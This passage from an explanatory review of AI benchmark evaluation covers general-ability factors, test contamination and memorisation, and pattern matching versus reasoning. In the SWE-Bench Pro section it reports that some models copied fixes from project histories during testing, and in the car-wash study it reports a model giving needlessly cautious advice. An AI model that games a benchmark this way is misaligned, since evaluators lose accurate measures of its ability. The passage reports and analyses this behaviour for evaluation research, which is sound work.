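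Kearns also proposed a model in which size affects several abilities, and it produced two main factors, at 41% and 36%, instead of one dominant factor. He attributes this change to handling size properly, but he got almost the same split, 41% and 37%, when he left size out and only rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and the 100% ceiling. Whether one factor dominates can therefore depend on how a researcher scales the scores.

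Release date has a similar effect to size. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed 19 models scored on the same five benchmarks. The main component of the scores explained 90% of the variance. After he subtracted a steady upward trend over time, it explained 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. So among models of the same age, those that did better on one benchmark still tended to do better on the others, although 19 models is a small sample.

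Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested newer systems using a leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. It listed 421 configurations (models at a particular reasoning-effort setting) with scores on most of 12 benchmarks. Zhu ran his main tests on the 96 that had all 12 scores. The mean correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. He extracted three factors, and the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. Release date explained about half of the variance in models' scores on that factor (R² = 0.505). After adjusting for date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%, but with so few models, the 95% interval for the drop was −5.3 to 32.7 points, so there may have been no drop.

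Adjusting for size and date does not make them rival explanations to general ability. A larger model may do better at everything because training at that scale gave it a general ability, or because it acquired more of many separate skills. Subtracting the effect of size would remove part of the general ability in the first case and part of each skill in the second, and the correlations could look the same in both.

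### How well one index predicts other tests

The best argument for taking the general factor seriously is that it predicts scores that weren't used to calculate it. Zhu held out one benchmark at a time and predicted models' scores on it from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks that interested him most, which imitate paid work or tasks requiring several steps with tools, the plain average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variance. Release date and size alone explained 46%, so a model's other scores add a good deal of information beyond its age and size.

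Zhu tested in two ways whether the four economic benchmarks measure something that ordinary ones miss, and the results differed. In the structural test, the four did not form a separate factor after he controlled for release date. He kept only factors larger than those found in random data of the same size, and only one factor qualified. In the predictive test, three factors predicted the hidden scores better than the plain average did, raising the variance explained from 77% to 81%.

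The results are compatible, because with only 96 configurations a second factor has to be quite large to stand out from random data, while a small improvement in prediction is easier to detect. The improvement was about the same for the other eight benchmarks, so it does not show that the economic ones measure something special. It also appeared only with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, and reversed with methods that use decision trees. Zhu's evidence therefore favours one strong general dimension with some weaker structure.

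When Zhu hid one economic benchmark and predicted its scores, the other three economic benchmarks stayed among the predictors, and all 12 benchmarks came from the same leaderboard. His test therefore shows that performance is correlated across familiar kinds of benchmark, which is weaker evidence of one general ability than success at a task unlike any of them.

### What remains after the first component

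Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. The small gap suggests that a benchmark's category matters, but only a little. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. It uses the overlap between benchmarks to put models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that they can be compared over periods long enough for individual benchmarks to saturate.

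Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what a single scale leaves out. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. The first combination captured a large share of the variation. The share captured by the second was on the borderline of what random data could produce, and the shares captured by the others were small enough to be noise.

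Models with a high score on the second component are good at agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions with tools, but bad at vision and apparently at mathematics. The component is nicknamed "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. If it is real, it may reflect one company's choices about what to train for, and need not correspond to a natural division between kinds of thinking.

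After Krakauer removed the main component from his five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations turned negative, which he interprets as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. Much of this follows from the arithmetic. Once a model's overall level is subtracted, any score above that level on one test must be offset by a score below it on another. With five tests that count about equally, the average correlation would be about −0.25 whatever the models were like, and Krakauer found −0.24. His two clearly positive pairs (competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming) are better evidence of specialisation because they go against this tendency.

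Researchers disagree on how many factors there are. Zhu notes that an earlier study led by Ryan Burnell found three in 29 models, that Maimon and colleagues found eight in 60, and that the counts differ partly because researchers use different rules for deciding which factors to keep.

### From a factor to an ability

Krakauer distinguishes a general factor, which summarises test scores, from a general ability that causes them. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that a general factor can exist without a general ability. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills and each test draws equally on 60 of them, picked at random. Any two tests will share about 36 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 0.6, which is higher than the average correlation between people's test scores. The tests would yield a strong general factor without any general ability.

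Narrow optimisation, repeated for many subjects, can produce the same correlations between test scores as general ability. This could easily happen with language models. A company with a larger budget can train on more mathematics, program code and legal text. Its models would then improve on all three kinds of test, and a comparison across companies would show a general factor.

Finding a general factor across models also does not show that any one of them contains a mechanism for general ability. Cars built in 2020 have better brakes, engines and heaters than cars built in 1960, so a study of both would find a strong factor of general car quality. But no single part of a car produces that factor, and repairing the heater would not improve the brakes. To show that a model has a general ability in the causal sense, researchers would have to change the mechanism thought to produce it inside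 that model and see performance change on many unrelated tasks.

Factor analysis also uses only the differences between models, so it misses whatever they have in common. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage. If every model in a sample got zero on a memory test, that test could not correlate with anything, and the general factor would not reflect the weakness. The same problem occurs at the top of the scale, where Desai and colleagues had to leave out their saturated benchmarks because models' scores were too close together to rank.

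Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has learned from its training. They discuss a test that the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two *Jeopardy!* champions. Experts on human intelligence would write a new set of IQ tests, and the machine would have to take them without its builders adding data or programs to suit the questions. Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models may have partly met this standard already, since developers know that they should not train on the benchmarks. This would be true only if the test questions stayed out of the training data.

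## Memorisation of test questions and answers

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers, or close variants of them, in a system's training data. It doesn't prove memorisation, because the model may have retained nothing useful. A model that remembers an answer might also have solved the problem without it. Evidence of contamination therefore doesn't show how much of a score to discount.

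### From exact copies to shared methods

Suppose a test includes this question: "Pens cost £3 each, and the shop takes £5 off orders over £20. How much do 9 pens cost?" The answer is £22. The training data could overlap with this question to four different degrees.

| Overlap | Text in the training data | Answer given there |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | The same question, word for word | £22 |
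| Light rewording | "A shop sells pens at £3 and gives £5 off any order above £20. What do 9 pens cost?" | £22 |
| Same problem in other words | "A taxi charges £3 a mile, with £5 off fares over £20. What is the fare for 9 miles?" | £22 |
| Same solution template | "Tickets cost £8 each, with £10 off orders over £50. How much do 7 tickets cost?" | £46 |

A model that has memorised the taxi question can get the pens question right by repeating the taxi answer, provided it recognises that the problems match. A model that has stored only the ticket question needs more than memorisation, because repeating £46 would be wrong. It has to apply the stored method to new numbers, which takes some skill, even if the skill is shallow. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) cites work by Yan and colleagues in which strong models recited templates for elementary problems and did much worse after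 minor changes. This is pattern matching, because the model applies a stored method where it no longer fits.

### Searching the training data

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the test questions. A developer cuts each question into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words and deletes any training document that contains one. OpenAI used runs of this length for GPT-3 and strings of 50 characters for GPT-4.

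Searching the training data for test questions catches verbatim copies but misses most rewordings. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists what can remain after a developer deletes the exact questions, including paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data. Outsiders usually can't run the search, because most companies keep their training data secret.

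Olmo 3 is an exception, since its makers publish its training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for semantic duplicates in all the data from the later stages of Olmo 3's training and in a 1% sample of the rest. Semantic duplicates are texts that differ in wording from a test question but would teach a model enough to solve it. The taxi question would count, and so would a more general problem with the same solution. Software picked out the texts closest in meaning to each question, and a language model judged whether they were duplicates.

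Every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the questions from the programming contest site CodeForces. Spiesberger and colleagues tested the filters that developers have published. The best one removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All of them together removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and under 1% of the MBPP ones. The Olmo team's filtering had also missed exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, an error the team has since fixed.

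Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and its accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on both halves. The gain on the half without duplicates can't be memorisation, because the extra training didn't include those answers, and it looks more like narrow optimisation. Scores on a related benchmark, TrueDetective, stayed flat, but this is weak evidence that the gain was narrow, because the model was close to guessing on that benchmark throughout. Training on duplicates of ZebraLogic questions did not help. Training on duplicates of MBPP questions also raised the score on a different programming test, HumanEval, from 55% to 67%.

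In a run meant to be more realistic, duplicates made up 5% of the training examples, and the gain on the other half of MuSR was 10 to 11 points. Spiesberger and colleagues based the 5% on how often MBPP duplicates occur in Olmo 3's data. They had found no MuSR duplicates there, so the experiment shows how much duplicates at this rate can raise scores, but not whether they affected MuSR scores in practice.

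### Finishing a truncated question

Someone without access to the training data can give a model the start of a test question and see whether it writes the rest word for word. Wu, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), using the first 60% of each question in several mathematics benchmarks. The table shows the share of questions that two models completed exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
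|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath (2022) | 0.4% | 0% |

The Qwen model also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly without seeing how they ended. An ability to guess the missing text does not explain this result, because the model got only 2% right on the newest version of LiveMathBench. Publishing a test evidently doesn't guarantee that models will memorise it, since MinervaMath had been public for years and the model completed only one of its 272 questions.

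A few question endings are easy to guess. Both models completed 5% of LiveMathBench questions when given 80% of the text, so the test needs a comparison with questions the model can't have seen. The test also misses models that have stored an answer without the question's exact wording, and models trained not to recite. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends treating "no contamination detected" as the result of one method with limited access, and not as evidence of clean training data.

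Memorisation can also mislead researchers about how to train models. Several groups had reported that Qwen's MATH-500 score rose even when they rewarded its answers at random during training. When Wu and colleagues repeated the procedure on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. They concluded that random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve stored answers. This is plausible, but long arithmetic problems are a different kind of task from competition mathematics. In their own results, much of the gain on MATH-500 also only restored the score Qwen already got without a chat format.

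### Rewriting the question

A model that can solve a problem should still solve it after someone rewrites it without making it harder, but a model that relies on recall may fail. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) uses this idea to score memorisation of logic puzzles, based on how inconsistently a model performs when a puzzle changes slightly.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, applied it to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. A model gets the bug report and the project's code and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. Chen and colleagues disguised the projects in four ways. They reworded the bug report, renamed files and functions throughout (QuerySet might become LedgerSuite), changed the order of the code within files, and rewrote the code near the bug so that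 it looked different but behaved the same. Reviewers checked samples of 100 tasks for each change and confirmed the problem was unchanged.

With all four changes, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1's from 44.6% to 36.2%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's score fell by 14.4 points, but it was tested on only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Rewording the bug report made almost no difference by itself, while renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points.

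The disguise might simply make the tasks harder. To check, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks that people had created after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise doesn't add difficulty, but the sample is small. If the model's successes had fallen by the same proportion as on the old tasks, it would have solved only four or five fewer.

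Some of the drop probably reflects ordinary knowledge of the code. A programmer with years of experience in the web framework Django would also slow down if someone renamed everything in it, even if she had memorised none of the fixes. In one Django task, the disguise increased the number of actions from 37 to 217, but the submitted fix was the same. The drop could also understate recall, because a model may recognise a famous bug despite the disguise.

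### Contamination and faulty tests in SWE-bench

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites contamination and faulty tests as reasons. The two problems need to be considered separately because contamination can raise scores while faulty tests can lower them.

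To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the bug report and the exact fix. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same with short hints. OpenAI published examples but no rate. Chen and colleagues measured one with a similar probe, in which people revealed each bug report piece by piece and checked whether the model added details it had not been given. Each model showed signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the fix or the hidden tests on more than 18%. The larger figure includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which it might have guessed.

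Engineers looked for faulty tests in 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. In most of the 82, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix or checked for features that the bug report never mentioned. Such faults lower the score of a model that solves the stated problem.

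Recall also helps more when tests are faulty. In one Django task, the hidden tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the bug report doesn't specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If it solved all 31 through recall, that would account for about 6 points of its score.

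OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, where OpenAI's probe had found less contamination and no model had reproduced a complete fix. It withdrew the advice in July 2026 because of faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that reject good fixes, and others have tests so lenient that incomplete fixes pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 tasks posted on LessWrong, found that lenient tests were the most common fault.

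The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would give a model only about 70%, so roughly 10 points or more must come from broken tasks. Lenient tests could account for many of those points without any memorisation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models, during the test, copied fixes from the projects' records of past changes. A harness that hides those records would prevent this copying, but it would not stop a model from recalling answers it had memorised.

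### Writing an equivalent test

Researchers can also write a new test that matches the old one and compare the scores. Suppose a model gets 94% on 1,000 public questions and 90% on 1,000 fresh ones. The gap is 4 points, and its standard error is

√(0.94 × 0.06 / 1,000 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000) ≈ 0.012

or 1.2 points. The 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 6.4 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

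The fresh questions could still be harder. If people who had seen neither test also scored 4 points lower on the fresh one, difficulty would explain the model's whole gap. The comparison of people's scores has to be about as precise as the comparison of the model's scores. If people scored 3 points lower, with a standard error of 2 points, the model's remaining gap would be 1 point with a standard error of 2.3, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

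The best-known study of this kind is now mainly of historical interest, because much stronger models have replaced the ones it tested. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K in number of steps and size of answers. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. Fourteen other people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes, although a test with so few people could easily miss a difference of a few per cent.

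Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, and nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them. The leading models of the time scored about the same on both tests, which is further evidence that the new problems weren't harder. Models with larger drops also tended to assign a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K, as expected if they had partly memorised it. Ulurmak and Kurban caution that the study doesn't rule out every other explanation. The models with the largest drops could still do arithmetic. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

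An equivalent test can't detect narrow training. The model that improved on both halves of MuSR would probably have scored as well on new MuSR questions as on the original ones.

### Contests newer than the model

Mathematics contests provide new questions every year. If a model came out before a contest, its training data can't contain that contest's questions. *MathArena* (2025) reports tests of more than 50 models on contests held in 2025. Many of them scored 10% to 20% higher on the 2024 AIME than on the 2025 one, which *MathArena* attributes to contamination. This fits the truncation test, in which Qwen could complete a fifth of the 2024 questions and none from 2025. But nobody matched the two contests for difficulty, so part of the gap may reflect easier questions in 2024 rather than recall.

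Programming results show more clearly how comparing unmatched tests can mislead. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of the 110 newer tasks. After Chen and colleagues disguised the old tasks, it still solved 35.6% of them. Much of the gap between old and new tasks is therefore probably due to the new ones being harder, unless the model recalled many of the old solutions despite the disguise.

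Contests that require proofs are a stricter test than those that require only a number. MathArena's judges grade written proofs criterion by criterion, according to Stanford AIMS's *MathArena*. The most famous proof contest is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which sets six problems for top school students from around the world. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced scores of 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. About 10% of the human contestants won gold.

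Only Google DeepMind's score was official. Dawn (2025) quotes the IMO's president confirming it and saying that graders found most of the solutions easy to follow. OpenAI ran its own evaluation. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI as saying that its model worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access.

Neither company had released the model it used. Tomorrow's World Today reports that researchers tried three public models on the same problems and none got more than 13 points. Those models had some ability on new problems, though it was limited. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* notes that the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved one problem when allowed the best of four attempts, and argues that the gold medals realised a potential already visible in earlier models. Six problems are a small sample,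 but memorised answers are a poor explanation for five complete proofs written within days of the contest.

### How many marks recall adds

A gap between old and new questions shows how many marks recall adds, which can be far fewer than the number of answers a model remembers. Take the model that scores 90% on fresh questions. If it has also memorised the answers to a share m of the public test, and those questions are typical of the rest, its public score will be

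0.90 + 0.10 × m

A public score of 94% then gives m = 0.4, meaning the model has memorised 40% of the answers. It gained only 4 points from this because it would have solved most of those questions anyway. This may explain why Chen and colleagues found signs of recall on most of SWE-bench Verified, yet scores fell by only 6 to 11 points when they disguised the full set of tasks.

These comparisons are consistent with recall adding between almost nothing and about 20 points to scores on well-known public tests, though the higher figures probably include differences in difficulty. Recall could therefore reverse the ranking of two leading models or lift a score from good to near-perfect, but it adds too little to account for most of a score of 90%. The estimate is least certain for the newest and largest models, because their training data are secret and few researchers have tested them on matched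 questions.

A model also can't recall an answer that nobody had written down when training ended. Recall therefore can't explain the solution of a research problem that was still open then, or a correct proof for a new olympiad problem unless an equivalent problem had already appeared. A model can still reach a new answer with an old method, which it may have chosen only because the question looked familiar.

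## Pattern matching instead of reasoning

School problems that mention a discount usually call for multiplication by a percentage, so a model that multiplies whenever the word "discount" appears will get most of them right. Critics call this pattern matching, but they use the phrase for three different claims, and test results are relevant to only two of them.

### Shortcuts, interpolation and "only statistics"

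The claim is usually that a system relies on shortcuts like this one. If so, it should fail on easy questions where the cue misleads, such as a problem about a discount that expired last week, and do well on harder questions where the cue still works.

Other critics use "pattern matching" to mean interpolation, which is filling in answers between known cases. Suppose a program is given the squares of the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and draws a smooth curve through them. It will get the square of 4.5 almost exactly right and the square of 50 badly wrong, while a program that multiplies the number by itself will get both right. If a system interpolates, its accuracy should therefore fall as questions get further from its training examples, however they are worded. This is hard to check in a large language model whose training data are secret, but researchers can do it with small models they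 train themselves.

The remaining claim is that a model is "only statistics", or only predicts the next word. This describes how developers train a model. It would still be true of a model that had learned the exact rules of arithmetic, since following those rules is an excellent way to predict what comes after "7 × 8 =", so no score could count against the claim. McDermott found the same fault in the complaint that Deep Blue only searched blindly. Some philosophers, notably John Searle, argue that a machine could behave perfectly and understand nothing, but that argument implies nothing about test results.

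### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who appeared to do arithmetic. When his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, or a visitor asked for a sum, Hans tapped out the answer with a hoof. In 1904 a commission looked for trickery and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans did well when the questioner knew the answer and stood in view, and failed when either condition was missing. Without realising it, questioners who knew the answer leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up at the right tap. Hans stopped tapping when they straightened up.

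The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses the horse Clever Hans as a cautionary tale in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). Hans is a hard case because he would have passed the usual checks. He could answer sums that nobody had asked him before, and he could answer them for strangers, because his cue was present whenever somebody who knew the answer was watching. A system can therefore succeed on a held-out set and still lack the ability the test is supposed to measure. Hans did have a real skill, reading people's posture, but his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, mistook it for arithmetic.

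Pfungst found the cue because he guessed where it might be and removed it. Tests of language models also depend on such guesses. If a model still succeeds after a tester removes one cue, it may be relying on another that the tester didn't think of.

### Changing names, numbers and irrelevant details

Researchers call this kind of experiment a perturbation test. One type changes only details that shouldn't matter, as Chen and colleagues did when they disguised the SWE-bench projects. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test, and ran 25 models on them.

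The gap between a model's best and worst scores across versions was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues considered this a sign of fragile reasoning, since every version required the same steps. But if a model had an independent 80% chance of getting each question right, its scores on a 100-question test would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores would typically differ by about 18. The observed gaps are thus no larger than one would expect from a model that makes occasional slips.

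The change in average scores is better evidence. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the altered versions. Changing the names made little difference to the average, but changing the numbers lowered it. This could be because the models had partly memorised the originals or because they rely on shortcuts. For some models, including GPT-4o, the drop was negligible.

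The study's best-known experiment added an irrelevant remark to maths problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell the most, by over 65%, and the accuracy of o1-preview, one of the strongest models of the time, also fell significantly. In a follow-up, selected models were shown eight worked examples of the same question without the remark, but this did not restore the lost accuracy.

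The shortcut of subtracting a number that follows "but" explains this well, because that is usually the right step in school problems. But a pupil might also suspect by reasoning that the small kiwis don't count, since writers of school problems rarely mention a number for no reason.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compares misleading remarks with filler of the same length containing the same number, to separate the effect of a remark's meaning from that of extra text. When models reasoned step by step, the filler lowered accuracy by about 5 points and the misleading remark by roughly twice as much. Filler without digits made no measurable difference. So models were reacting partly to a stray number and partly to what the remark seemed to require. The failure persists, though it looks much smaller than the worst cases of 2024. The two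 studies used different models and remarks, so it's unclear how much of the difference is progress.

### Changing one fact that matters

A tester can also change one fact in a question so that the right answer changes. In February 2026 a question of this kind spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that the right answer is weak evidence of reasoning too, since a model might answer "drive" without taking into account that the car is needed, just because driving usually seems the safer advice. A tester can check by asking about a trip to the same car wash to buy a gift card, where only a model that took the need for the car into account will switch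 to walking.

Li and colleagues built 100 such pairs, in which the two versions differ by as little as one word. In one pair, a couch that is too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. They scored each model by its selectivity, the probability that it picks the cautious option when the hidden constraint applies minus the probability that it does so when the constraint is absent. A model that always gives the same advice scores 0, and one that always gets both versions right scores 1.

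| | Cautious option, constraint applies | Cautious option, constraint absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

Claude Opus 4.6 would have a perfect score on the usual kind of test, which contains only the first version of each question, but it gave needlessly cautious advice in almost a fifth of the cases without a constraint. Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters. The human figure is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which most raters agreed.

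Li and colleagues also tested seven models whose internal probabilities they could read, varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Distance should affect whether someone walks or drives to a coffee shop, but not to a car wash, where they need the car. Yet the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way in both cases. The need to bring the car only shifted the whole curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, got the car-wash question right because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. These models therefore weighed the need for the car against the short distance, when that need should have settled the matter.

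Models fail in the same way on riddles, where the cue is the form of the question. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one of the originals, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. Looking for a trick caused 90.8% of the mistakes on the altered versions.

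Memorisation seems to have caused part of this. The models could complete up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word when given the first 40% of each one. A model that had memorised a riddle was more likely to solve it and less likely to solve the altered version. But Fascendini and colleagues did not let any model use its extended reasoning mode, so the results may not hold for models that work through a problem before answering. Even without that mode, Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to a literal reading on most of the altered riddles.

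### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made a broader claim about models that do reason at length before answering. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they tested these models on four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

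On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to drop sharply at about seven or eight, and eventually fell to almost zero for all of them. Near that point they also began to reason less, although they were well below their token limits. Including the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

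*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, attributed the failures to the experiment. It argued that the models were cutting their answers short because the lists of moves were so long. When asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. The reply also pointed out that the models had lost marks for failing to solve river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzles, actors and their agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

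The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues withdrew those cases. They noted that models mostly failed even with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. The objection about length is weaker. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens (word fragments) per move, the eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens out of a limit of 64,000. The models also made illegal or wrong moves, typically around move 40 of 255, which stopping early would not explain. The short program is also weak evidence of reasoning, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise and its solution is easy to memorise.

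Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they avoided long answers by asking for only a few moves at a time. But it reliably solved the river crossing for 100 pairs with a boat for four. That puzzle is long but easy, because two pairs can cross, one pair can row back, and repeating this gets everyone over in 197 crossings. Four or five pairs with a boat for three were much harder for the model, because very few sequences of crossings work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle requires.

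A simpler explanation of the collapse is that small errors accumulate over many moves. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would finish the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle almost never. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation with a version of the puzzle whose disks have random labels, which makes a memorised list of moves useless. Accuracy collapsed in the same way and fitted a curve for accumulating random errors. But a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation. At a constant rate, a model that usually makes an error by move 40 of a larger puzzle would finish the 31-move, five-disk puzzle only about half the time. The models do better than that, so they must make more errors per move when there are more disks.

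The weakness persists in models of 2026. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on problems of adjustable depth. At depth 15, Sol solved 10 out of 10 and Opus solved 6. At depth 127, each solved 3 out of 100. Letting the models use software tools largely prevented the collapse. This is mainly a problem of reliability over long calculations, and most people would also lose their place in a 255-move puzzle without taking notes. It is poor evidence of shortcuts, because the longer puzzles don't set a misleading cue against the right answer.

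### Right answers from unintended rules

A model may also get the right answer by using a rule the test's designers did not intend. A study from Mitchell's group, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi et al., 2025), looked for this in ConceptARC, a set of simple puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI. Each puzzle is built around one concept, such as "inside and outside". The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. Beger and colleagues asked three models for the rule as well as the answer, then compared the models' rules with rules people had written in an earlier study.

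In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the arbitrary number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule worked on the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In other puzzles, such rules happened to give the right answer.

OpenAI's o3 got about 76% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because about another 19% of people's correct answers came with a rule that was missing or too unclear to classify. If people had used unintended or wrong rules for all of those, their share would be about 26%, nearly the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points. People also saw pictures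 while the models saw grids of numbers, which makes rules about numbers more likely. Beger and colleagues accept that people might use similar shortcuts if they saw the numbers, and object only to inferring humanlike abstraction from the score.

The same study also suggests that accuracy can understate how well a model understands the puzzles. When the models saw pictures, o3 got only 29.2% of the grids right but gave the intended rule 40.0% of the time. It often understood the puzzle but drew the answer incorrectly.

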